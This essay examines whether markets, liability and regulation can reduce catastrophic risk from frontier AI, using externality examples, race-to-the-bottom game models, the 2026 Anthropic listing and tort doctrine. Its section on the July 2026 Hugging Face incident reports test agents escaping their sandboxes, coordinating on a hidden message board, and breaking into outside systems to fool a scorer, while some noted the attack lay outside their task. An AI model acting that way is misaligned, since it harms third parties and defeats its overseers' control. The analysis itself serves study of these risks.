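# Whether law and markets can reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and what developers can do themselves

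## What problem are law and markets being asked to solve?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. There are few such companies, partly because entry is so expensive. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Most of these models come from the United States and China. Other companies use them to build products in fields such as healthcare, finance and education, and those products affect billions of people.

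Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, damage beyond any company's ability to pay, or permanent loss of human control over AI. Misuse could cause such harm, for example if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. Loss of control could also cause catastrophic harm, if an AI system pursued ends that nobody gave it and people could no longer stop or correct it. A third possibility is that a model that helps run a power grid or a payment network fails. Bengio and colleagues warn that one fault can spread across several sectors at once because many applications depend on the same few models.

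Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by late 2030. The study presents these figures as beliefs, and there is reason to think they are too high. Eighteen risks at 10 percent each would mean that, on average, nearly two reach catastrophe within five years, though this is a little less extreme than it sounds because one event could count under two headings. People asked for 24 probabilities may well overestimate the small ones. But with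 losses this large, even a 1 percent chance would justify a good deal of spending on prevention.

A developer may spend too little on safety even if nobody there wishes anyone harm. The standard explanation in economics is the externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction, so the decision-maker does not pay it. Suppose $20 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would save $100 million on average. But if only $1 billion of the loss would fall on the developer and the rest on strangers, the developer's own expected saving is $10 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will skip the testing, leaving society $80 million worse off on average.

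The $20 million is a safety cost, meaning the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. The time may matter more than the money, since a rival can launch first during a month of testing. Companies do not pursue only profit, and many people who work on AI care a great deal about what it does, but they also need good information about the risk. Well-meaning managers will still skip the test if they think an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is.

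### The ordinary reasons to take care

Most industries have this problem in some form, and most have found ways to manage it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI, lists market incentives, liability and regulation as three ordinary reasons for companies to take care.

Markets encourage safety through buyers, who pay less for a product they know is dangerous or go elsewhere, and an accident damages the maker's reputation. This only works if buyers can judge safety, and few can judge a large AI model, just as few airline passengers can inspect the flight software. Market incentives also do little to protect people who are not buyers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians as well as drivers. Car buyers have stronger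 reasons to care about the driver than about pedestrians.

Liability can make a developer take account of harm to third parties. If a court would make it pay the strangers' $9 billion, the developer bears the whole loss, and the $20 million test is well worth paying for. Whether courts would do so for AI is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues point out that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, the company that deployed the application, and the user. Regulation can require the test directly, whether or not running it would benefit the developer financially. But the regulator must know which tests are worth requiring and have some power over companies that can move abroad.

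Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first, but they have not fallen into a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects rivals to do so. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. AI developers face the same pressures in a weaker form. They also face a collective action problem, because each might prefer that all of them be careful but fear being the only one that is.

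Measures also differ in when they act. Some act before harm, such as testing rules, licences, inspections and a developer's own decision to hold back a release. Others act after it, such as damages awards, fines and the loss of customers. After-harm measures can still prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay will take precautions now. Officials don't have to know in advance which precautions are right, because the developer, which knows its system best, has a reason to find them. Before-harm measures require that knowledge early, when it is scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in useless rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

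### Why catastrophe is a hard case

Measures that apply after harm has occurred can work only if people and institutions survive to apply them. They work best when there have been many earlier accidents to learn from, as with faulty brakes. Catastrophes from AI would be rare and have little or no precedent. The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls them "algorithmic black swans", borrowing Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight. Without a series of past cases, buyers and courts have little basis for estimating the risk. Kolt adds that people, including lawmakers, tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure.

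The size of the loss is also a problem. A company can lose no more than it has, so the threat of damages beyond that point does nothing to deter it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In the example above, a developer worth $1.5 billion would gain at most $15 million from the test, so it would still skip the test even if the law held it responsible for every dollar of the loss.

In the worst cases, such as mass death on a large enough scale or a permanent loss of control, courts could not hold a developer liable and customers could not switch supplier. Future generations, who would bear much of the harm, cannot sue anybody today. Askell and colleagues also consider a sudden jump in AI progress, which could put one developer a decade ahead of everyone else in, say, cyberattack and defence. Customers' opinions of that developer would then hardly matter. They conclude that measures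 taken before harm occurs may work better in such a world, and allow that the same may be true if progress is merely very fast.

These features do not always occur together. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would bankrupt many companies, but courts and customers would remain, and survivors could learn from it. The case against relying on measures that take effect after harm is strongest for the most extreme disasters and weaker for smaller ones.

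### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was far from a catastrophe but had several of these features on a small scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, acting on their own over many steps, inside isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

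OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for about a week. Hugging Face caught it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and that the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

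OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as set. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models were seeking the answers to the test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce them. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack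 lay outside their task, but joined anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because the check they hoped to defeat was not part of OpenAI's version of the test.

The investigators acknowledge several limits. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mostly at a single week, and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no fee, but they say some judgment calls in the drafting were influenced by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

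The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached more outside sites than people had believed, including Vanderbilt University's. There they requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times and left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which the company updates as it learns more, still ranked the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe case it had found.

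This incident was small, but it was a textbook externality. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists because of a test it had not agreed to and did not know about. Market incentives had little effect on the danger beforehand, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so no customer could have turned it down. Legislators could not easily find out the extent of the problem either. According to a Fortune (2026) report of 7 September, Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of similar cases. The European Commission, by contrast, confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about another target, a German wiki.

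OpenAI's own figures give some support to reading the episode as an ordinary lapse. Its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public product, and OpenAI says that the monitoring it now has in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But this also roughly fits the externality argument, since the company had strong protections around the products its customers used and weaker ones around internal tests, where a failure would harm others. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI had a technical reason to leave some safeguards off and was already monitoring much of its other internal work. Better security also may not be enough. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that security controls alone will not prevent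 similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, and at the end of August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), agreed that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them. Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. Amodei reasons that the agents behaved badly enough to cause a disaster and lacked only the ability, and that abilities are growing quickly. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His reasoning about behaviour and ability is hard to dispute. His timetable is a guess without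 a calculation behind it, though he has more information than most people and publishing it does not obviously serve his company's interest.

### Too weak, or pointing the wrong way?

Two complaints about law and markets are easily confused. The first is that they give developers some incentive to take care, but not enough. In the testing example, testing saves the developer $10 million, but it would need to save more than $20 million for the developer to have a financial reason to test. The second is that they can reward risky development. On this view, skipping the test saves its cost and may also attract customers or investors, or even strengthen the company's position in court.

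If the incentives for safety are too weak, larger damages and stricter rules should help. If some incentives work against safety, strengthening them could make matters worse, and someone has to find the particular rule or reward causing the harm. Both problems could exist in different parts of the system. The Hugging Face incident fits the first fairly well but is little help in judging the second, since there is no evidence in the record that OpenAI gained from it.

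People also disagree about what developers' own practices are for. Some offer them as a substitute for law, at least where law would come too late. Askell and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that industry self-regulation or international oversight may do more than lawsuits and market reactions if progress comes in jumps. Others see developers' practices as a stopgap. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts are still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. Amodei treats voluntary steps as a complement to law. He has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals do, and wants governments to require other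 developers to do the same. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and says that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

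## Does competition for customers and investors reward safety or risk?

A developer has commercial reasons to make its systems behave well. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers loses money when the model invents a fee or leaks an account number, so the bank will pay more for a model that does neither. A developer can also lose sales after a scandal. Skilled researchers can choose between several employers, and some will not work for a company they think is reckless. If these pressures are strong enough, a developer that spends more on safety gets some of the money back, and its rivals have a reason to copy it.

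In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains how he tries to create a "race to the top", in which a company's safer practice wins it staff, customers or esteem, so rivals copy it. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and when they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also concedes that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and that his strategy contains a tension, because a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

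Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world while warning that such models are dangerous, and the race to the top is his main reason for thinking that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. He published the essay in the same month that Anthropic first sold shares to the public. He doesn't name the practices that attracted the recruits or the rivals involved, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The mechanism is still plausible, because researchers are scarce and can judge a developer's safety work far better than most customers can. It probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival can publish a safety policy in a few weeks, but holding back a finished model for six months could cost it billions of dollars, which may be more than it would lose by missing out on a few recruits.

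Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that auditing, procurement, investor due diligence and insurance could all help reward suppliers that can prove their AI is less risky. They point out that many large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks. Some suppliers have even offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep their sales up. A supplier that could prove its system was less risky would therefore have an advantage in selling it.

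In an audit, an outside firm checks a company's claims. When Zoom's use surged in the COVID-19 pandemic, it was criticized for weak encryption. It hired two security firms to examine its systems and then introduced end-to-end encryption for everyone. In procurement, a large buyer can set conditions before it signs a contract. The US military, which Tomei and colleagues describe as the world's largest single customer, requires its suppliers, including foreign companies, to meet cybersecurity standards. A government could likewise refuse to buy a model whose developer had not passed certain tests.

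Due diligence is the checking that investors do before they put money into a company. Tomei and colleagues describe how an investor might value an AI project with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a cautious developer offers an average return of 90 with a spread of 10, and a reckless one offers 100 with a spread of 50. An investor with λ = 0.5 values the cautious developer at 85 and the reckless one at 75. But Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low when a technology is hyped. With λ = 0.1, the values become 89 and 95, so the investor funds the reckless developer.

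A larger problem is that E(X) counts only the investor's own gains and losses, so it includes harm to strangers only if someone makes the company pay for it. Tomei and colleagues recognise this and do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. Their example of investor pressure is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements and lost 55 percent of its market value, after which investors pressed it to disclose more about its risks. Investors had a strong reason to do this because BP had to pay for much of the damage, but their pressure came after the spill.

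### What buyers do not see or do not pay for

Buyers can tell whether a model makes mistakes in their own work, but not how likely it is to cause a disaster. Suppose one developer runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 0.1 percent risk. After five years, there is about a 95 percent chance that neither has had a catastrophe, in which case buyers will see identical records even though one developer is ten times as dangerous. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting for failures to reveal the difference is little use when the failures may be irreversible. Buyers also cannot simply rely on the developers' test results, given the evidence from Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

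Buyers reward the kinds of safety they notice. Some of the work that makes a model reliable for a bank probably also makes it less likely to do something catastrophic. But a developer that cares only about sales will spend its next million dollars fixing the errors customers complain about, and it may spend nothing on a danger that no customer can detect.

Even with better information, buyers would pay mainly for their own protection, and the victims may be third parties, as Hugging Face was. A buyer may even want fewer restrictions than the developer does. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, a customer powerful enough to raise standards through procurement. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, since these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully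 autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or stay away. In this case a large buyer punished a developer for a restriction, although the restriction concerned permitted uses rather than precautions against accidents.

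One company's accident can also hurt all the others. If the public stops trusting AI after a disaster, careful developers will lose sales as well. Suppose the industry loses $50 billion, spread in proportion to sales, and the developer responsible has a fifth of the market. It loses $10 billion and its rivals lose $40 billion, so it has only a fifth of the industry's incentive to prevent the accident. Politicians may also respond to the industry as a whole. In September 2026, after a run of AI safety failures, Trump had six companies sign a one-page pact on outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories included Google, Meta and Nvidia as well as OpenAI, whose models had broken into outside systems. Trump called the pact "morally binding". It probably cost the companies little, but a harsh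 law passed in response to the same failures could have been very expensive for all of them.

These weaknesses put careful companies at a disadvantage. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, returns to the subject in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, written with Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom. They accept that private bodies often have better technical knowledge than governments. But voluntary standards bind only those who opt in, and they think only a government can set a minimum that applies to everyone and stops less careful competitors from undercutting a responsible developer. They add that self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules by making it look as though someone is already overseeing the industry.

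### Why careful companies may still cut safety

Suppose two developers each earn $3 billion a year if both are careful and $1 billion if both cut safety to go faster. If only one cuts safety, it gets ahead and earns $5 billion, while its careful rival earns nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by cutting safety, whether its rival is careful ($5 billion instead of $3 billion) or not ($1 billion instead of nothing). The result is a collective action problem in which both cut safety and earn $1 billion, although both could have earned $3 billion.

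Askell and colleagues describe how far such a race to the bottom could go. When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals become more likely to finish behind it, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile. The companies may end up in roughly the same order as if they had all stayed careful, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues don't think competition is bad in itself, since a price war has the same structure and benefits customers. The problem arises when outsiders bear the harm from competition. Companies could in principle keep to an agreed level of safety while competing as hard as they like on everything else.

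Amodei is in effect claiming that the numbers are different. Suppose that a developer that cuts safety alone loses so many recruits and customers that it earns 2 instead of 5. Being careful is now the better choice if the rival is careful, since 3 is more than 2, but still the worse choice if the rival cuts safety. Both companies may therefore stay careful or both may keep cutting safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed some rivalries between states in this way. In a stag hunt, one company's visible restraint can matter a great deal because it changes what the others expect. But if cutting safety alone still earns 4, the same restraint just gives the rival an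 opportunity. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for AI, and they probably differ from one safety measure to another.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

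A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage D (Armstrong and colleagues write it as Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, because it has to make up the whole gap by taking more risk. Winning in this way is worth almost s − D to the rival. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival gets s(1 − e) on average. The rival will therefore undercut the leader if

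s − D > s(1 − e)

Subtracting s from both sides gives −D > −se, so the rival undercuts when s is greater than D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it sets its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is more than 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The leader cannot be more careful, because the rival would then gain by overtaking it. If the leader started at complete safety, for example, the rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the rival, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5. So the rival cuts its safety, the leader cuts its own to get back in front, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.4. The rival no longer gains by cutting further, because it would have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth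 just under 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

With the same technology and lead but e = 0.2, the teams mind losing less. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.2 = 1, and there is no disaster. The rival could still win by dropping its safety just below 0.8, but it would gain nothing, because a safe win by the leader is already worth 0.8 to it.

Armstrong and colleagues also examine what happens when teams know less about each other. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, winning depends more on ability and less on skimping on safety, so the risk is lower. For µ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

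| What the teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. If such a team takes more risk, it slightly improves its chance of winning but adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take that risk. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the values assumed. At the highest level of enmity, knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous, but in the table it is somewhat safer.

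Adding teams also usually raises the chance of disaster, because a close rival becomes more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

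Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish standardised information, including how much computing power they use and what their systems can do, so that buyers and investors can compare them. In the race model, however, this kind of knowledge leads teams to take more risks. Buyers could use information about precautions and accidents to reward care without showing rivals where they stand in the race. But it is hard to publish safety information without also revealing capabilities. For example, competitors can learn something about how good a model is from a report on whether it could help to make a biological weapon. Developers already compare their models on the same public tests, so if the race model is right, much of the harm from this kind of disclosure may have happened already.

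### How much depends on the assumptions

The 60 percent should not be read as a forecast, because the model has no customers or courts and uses simple assumptions so that it can be solved. It is more useful for working out which facts about the real race matter most.

The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, but some safety work also makes a product better, and a careful company may recruit better researchers. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units, where k is less than 1. The rival then has to cut its safety by D/k to close the gap, and the same steps as before give the leader a safety level of D/(ke), up to a maximum of 1. With D = 0.2, e = 0.5 and k = 0.4, the leader is completely safe. So the race to the top can have a large effect without making safety profitable. In this example, it only has to offset three-fifths of the lost speed.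 This claim is more modest than Amodei's and easier to believe, though it will be false for some precautions, such as delaying a launch for six months, where none of the lost time is recovered.

Developers may also fear disaster more than the model implies. If a disaster would kill a company's leaders, its staff and their families, losing a race matters little by comparison. Suppose a disaster is worth −1.5 to each team instead of 0, while victory is still worth 1 and a rival's success 0.5. The loss from being beaten by a safe rival is then a fifth of the gap between disaster and victory, instead of half. This is equivalent to setting e at 0.2, which makes the leader in the example completely safe. This is a serious objection to the pessimistic reading of the model.

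But self-preservation encourages safety only if managers believe in the danger and expect to be among the victims. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer but leave its managers alive, losing the race could be nearly as bad for the company as causing the disaster, so e would be close to 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would then be about 0.2. The model may therefore overstate the risk of extinction and understate the risk of, say, a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage.

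Leads also change, whereas Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability at the start and end the game when someone wins. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead of each other. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some research on other industries finds that late entrants often do better. If coming second is a good outcome, e is small, which raises safety. But a leader that could lose its advantage next month will behave as though D is small, which lowers its safety again.

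Repeating the game can change the outcome. In the earlier example, where cutting safety alone earned 5, both developers cut safety because they met only once. Suppose instead that they make the same choice every year, and each stays careful until the other cuts safety, after which both cut it for good. Let d be how much a company values next year's earnings relative to this year's. Staying careful earns 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Cutting safety earns 5 now and 1 in each later year, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good whenever d is a half or more, and most companies value next year's money at well over half of this year's. Dasdan, in a November 2026 revision of the paper, gives an exact condition for this kind of arrangement to hold, with a computer-checked proof.

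The arrangement is demanding because the companies must be able to see when one of them has cut safety. Knowing more about a rival's conduct therefore helps, whereas in the 2013 model knowing more about its capability was often harmful. The companies must also expect to keep competing. If they think that whoever gets ahead this year will stay ahead for good, next year's earnings hardly matter to them and the threat of punishment does not deter them. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Dasdan does not claim that AI developers meet these conditions, and ranks advanced AI as harder to coordinate than climate change and nuclear weapons on a rough index.

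A legal minimum for safety would also change the race, even if it fell short of complete safety. If a completely safe leader is ahead by 0.2, a rival can overtake it only by letting its own safety fall below 0.8. If a regulator could hold every team to at least 0.8, the leader could choose complete safety without fear of losing. This is a numerical example of Hadfield and Freedman's argument about undercutting. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety, which nobody can do well at present.

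### What investors did in 2026

The race models treat companies as if they had no owners, but frontier developers depend on enormous amounts of outside money. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gives some evidence of how investors respond to catastrophic risk. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). US securities law requires a company to tell buyers of its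 shares what could go wrong, so the warning is partly a legal precaution.

Elsewhere, the prospectus has more direct evidence of the race to the bottom. Mills reports Anthropic's admission that its success depends on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If it missed certain payments, it could default on other debts and lose access to the computers it needs. In the race model, these commitments raise e, because they make falling behind more dangerous for the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and thought it played down the danger. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that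 the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Readers can discount these warnings a little because a prospectus is supposed to dwell on what could go wrong, but a company trying to sell shares has no reason to invent a conflict between its profits and its safety work.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had before (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares were priced at $83 and opened on 19 November at $111.50, which Constantin calculated as a value of more than $2 trillion (*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, still 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Bhuiyan gives a much lower value of $1.3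 trillion (*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The fall during the day explains only part of the gap, so Constantin and Bhuiyan probably counted the shares differently.

The price of Anthropic's shares relative to other shares might include no discount for the worst risk, even if every investor believed the warning and cared about it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy the world economy. If it did, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would every other company's. Selling Anthropic to buy a supermarket chain would not protect the investor, and one person's sale would not make the disaster any less likely. This is a collective action problem among investors, and it suggests that financial markets will be worst at discouraging the risks that matter most.

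They should do better with smaller disasters, which could ruin one developer without bringing down the rest of the market. But we can learn little about those from the first day of trading either. The 17 percent rise is measured against a price that the company and its banks had chosen, while the useful comparison would be with a similar company that took less risk. The warning was not new either. Nolan notes that Amodei had already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Some buyers may even have liked Anthropic because they thought it was more careful than its rivals. The sale does show that a company can warn of human extinction and still raise a record amount of money.

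On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that it had "a lot of stuff to do", including working out what safety and alignment would require. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to list. Later that month, he said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". If safety was the real reason for waiting, this is quite strong evidence that public investors can make a developer less careful, because the head of a leading company expected them to interfere with its safety decisions.

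The delay has other possible explanations. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, point out that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown sharply in the few days before Altman spoke. A company might well avoid selling shares at such a time, whatever it thought about safety. A prospectus would also have obliged OpenAI to describe its failures in detail. The delay did not leave the company short of money. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that on 29 September it launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent in everyday use. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Private investors also want returns, so staying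 off the stock market removes only some of the pressure.

Comparing two companies cannot show whether investors reward risk when the companies made different choices for several reasons at once. A better test would be how a developer's share price, funding and recruitment change when it delays a valuable model because of a safety concern. When trading opened, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". If Anthropic does hold back a model while a rival releases one, its shareholders' reaction will be much better evidence than anything they did on the first day of trading.

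## Can the threat of lawsuits make developers pay for catastrophic risk?

Shareholders have a reason to care about harm to strangers when a court can make their company pay for it, as BP's shareholders learned after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, even without a contract. A hospital that had never bought anything from an AI developer could sue if the developer's escaped agents wrecked its records.

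The threat of damages is weaker if victims often lose in court. In the earlier example, a $20 million test would save the developer $10 million and strangers $90 million on average. If the strangers won only one time in ten, the test would save the developer $10 million of its own losses and $9 million in damages. That total of $19 million is less than the test costs, so the developer would skip it.

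### What a victim has to prove

Most claims of this kind allege negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung apply US law to three imagined scenarios. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm using a model that its developer released without effective safeguards. They think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three. But when they wrote, courts had decided few if any cases about harm from general-purpose models, and each US state has its own tort law.

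Proving fault may be the hardest part of suing a developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wrote the best-known proposal for using tort law against catastrophic AI risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) points out that the victim must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that current law does not count declining to build the system as such a step. If nobody knows how to make a kind of model safe, a developer can follow current best practice, release the model, and owe nothing for the harm it causes.

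Courts also look at what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that falling short of industry standards is strong evidence of negligence. This helps when most developers are careful, since the law then puts pressure on the one that isn't. It helps much less when developers compete by cutting back on safety, because the standard may fall as they do. A court can still find a whole industry careless, but it would need expert testimony to do so, and many of the best experts have close ties to the developers.

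The victim must then prove causation. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Weil is fairly optimistic that many AI harms can be traced to one system and the company behind it, unlike the harm from greenhouse gases. That is probably true of a large cyberattack, where investigators have logs to work from. But the victim must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, and civil courts usually ask whether that is more likely than not. Suppose a developer skipped a test that had a 40 percent chance of catching a fatal flaw. Even if the test was well worth running, the claim may fail because the harm would probably have happened anyway.

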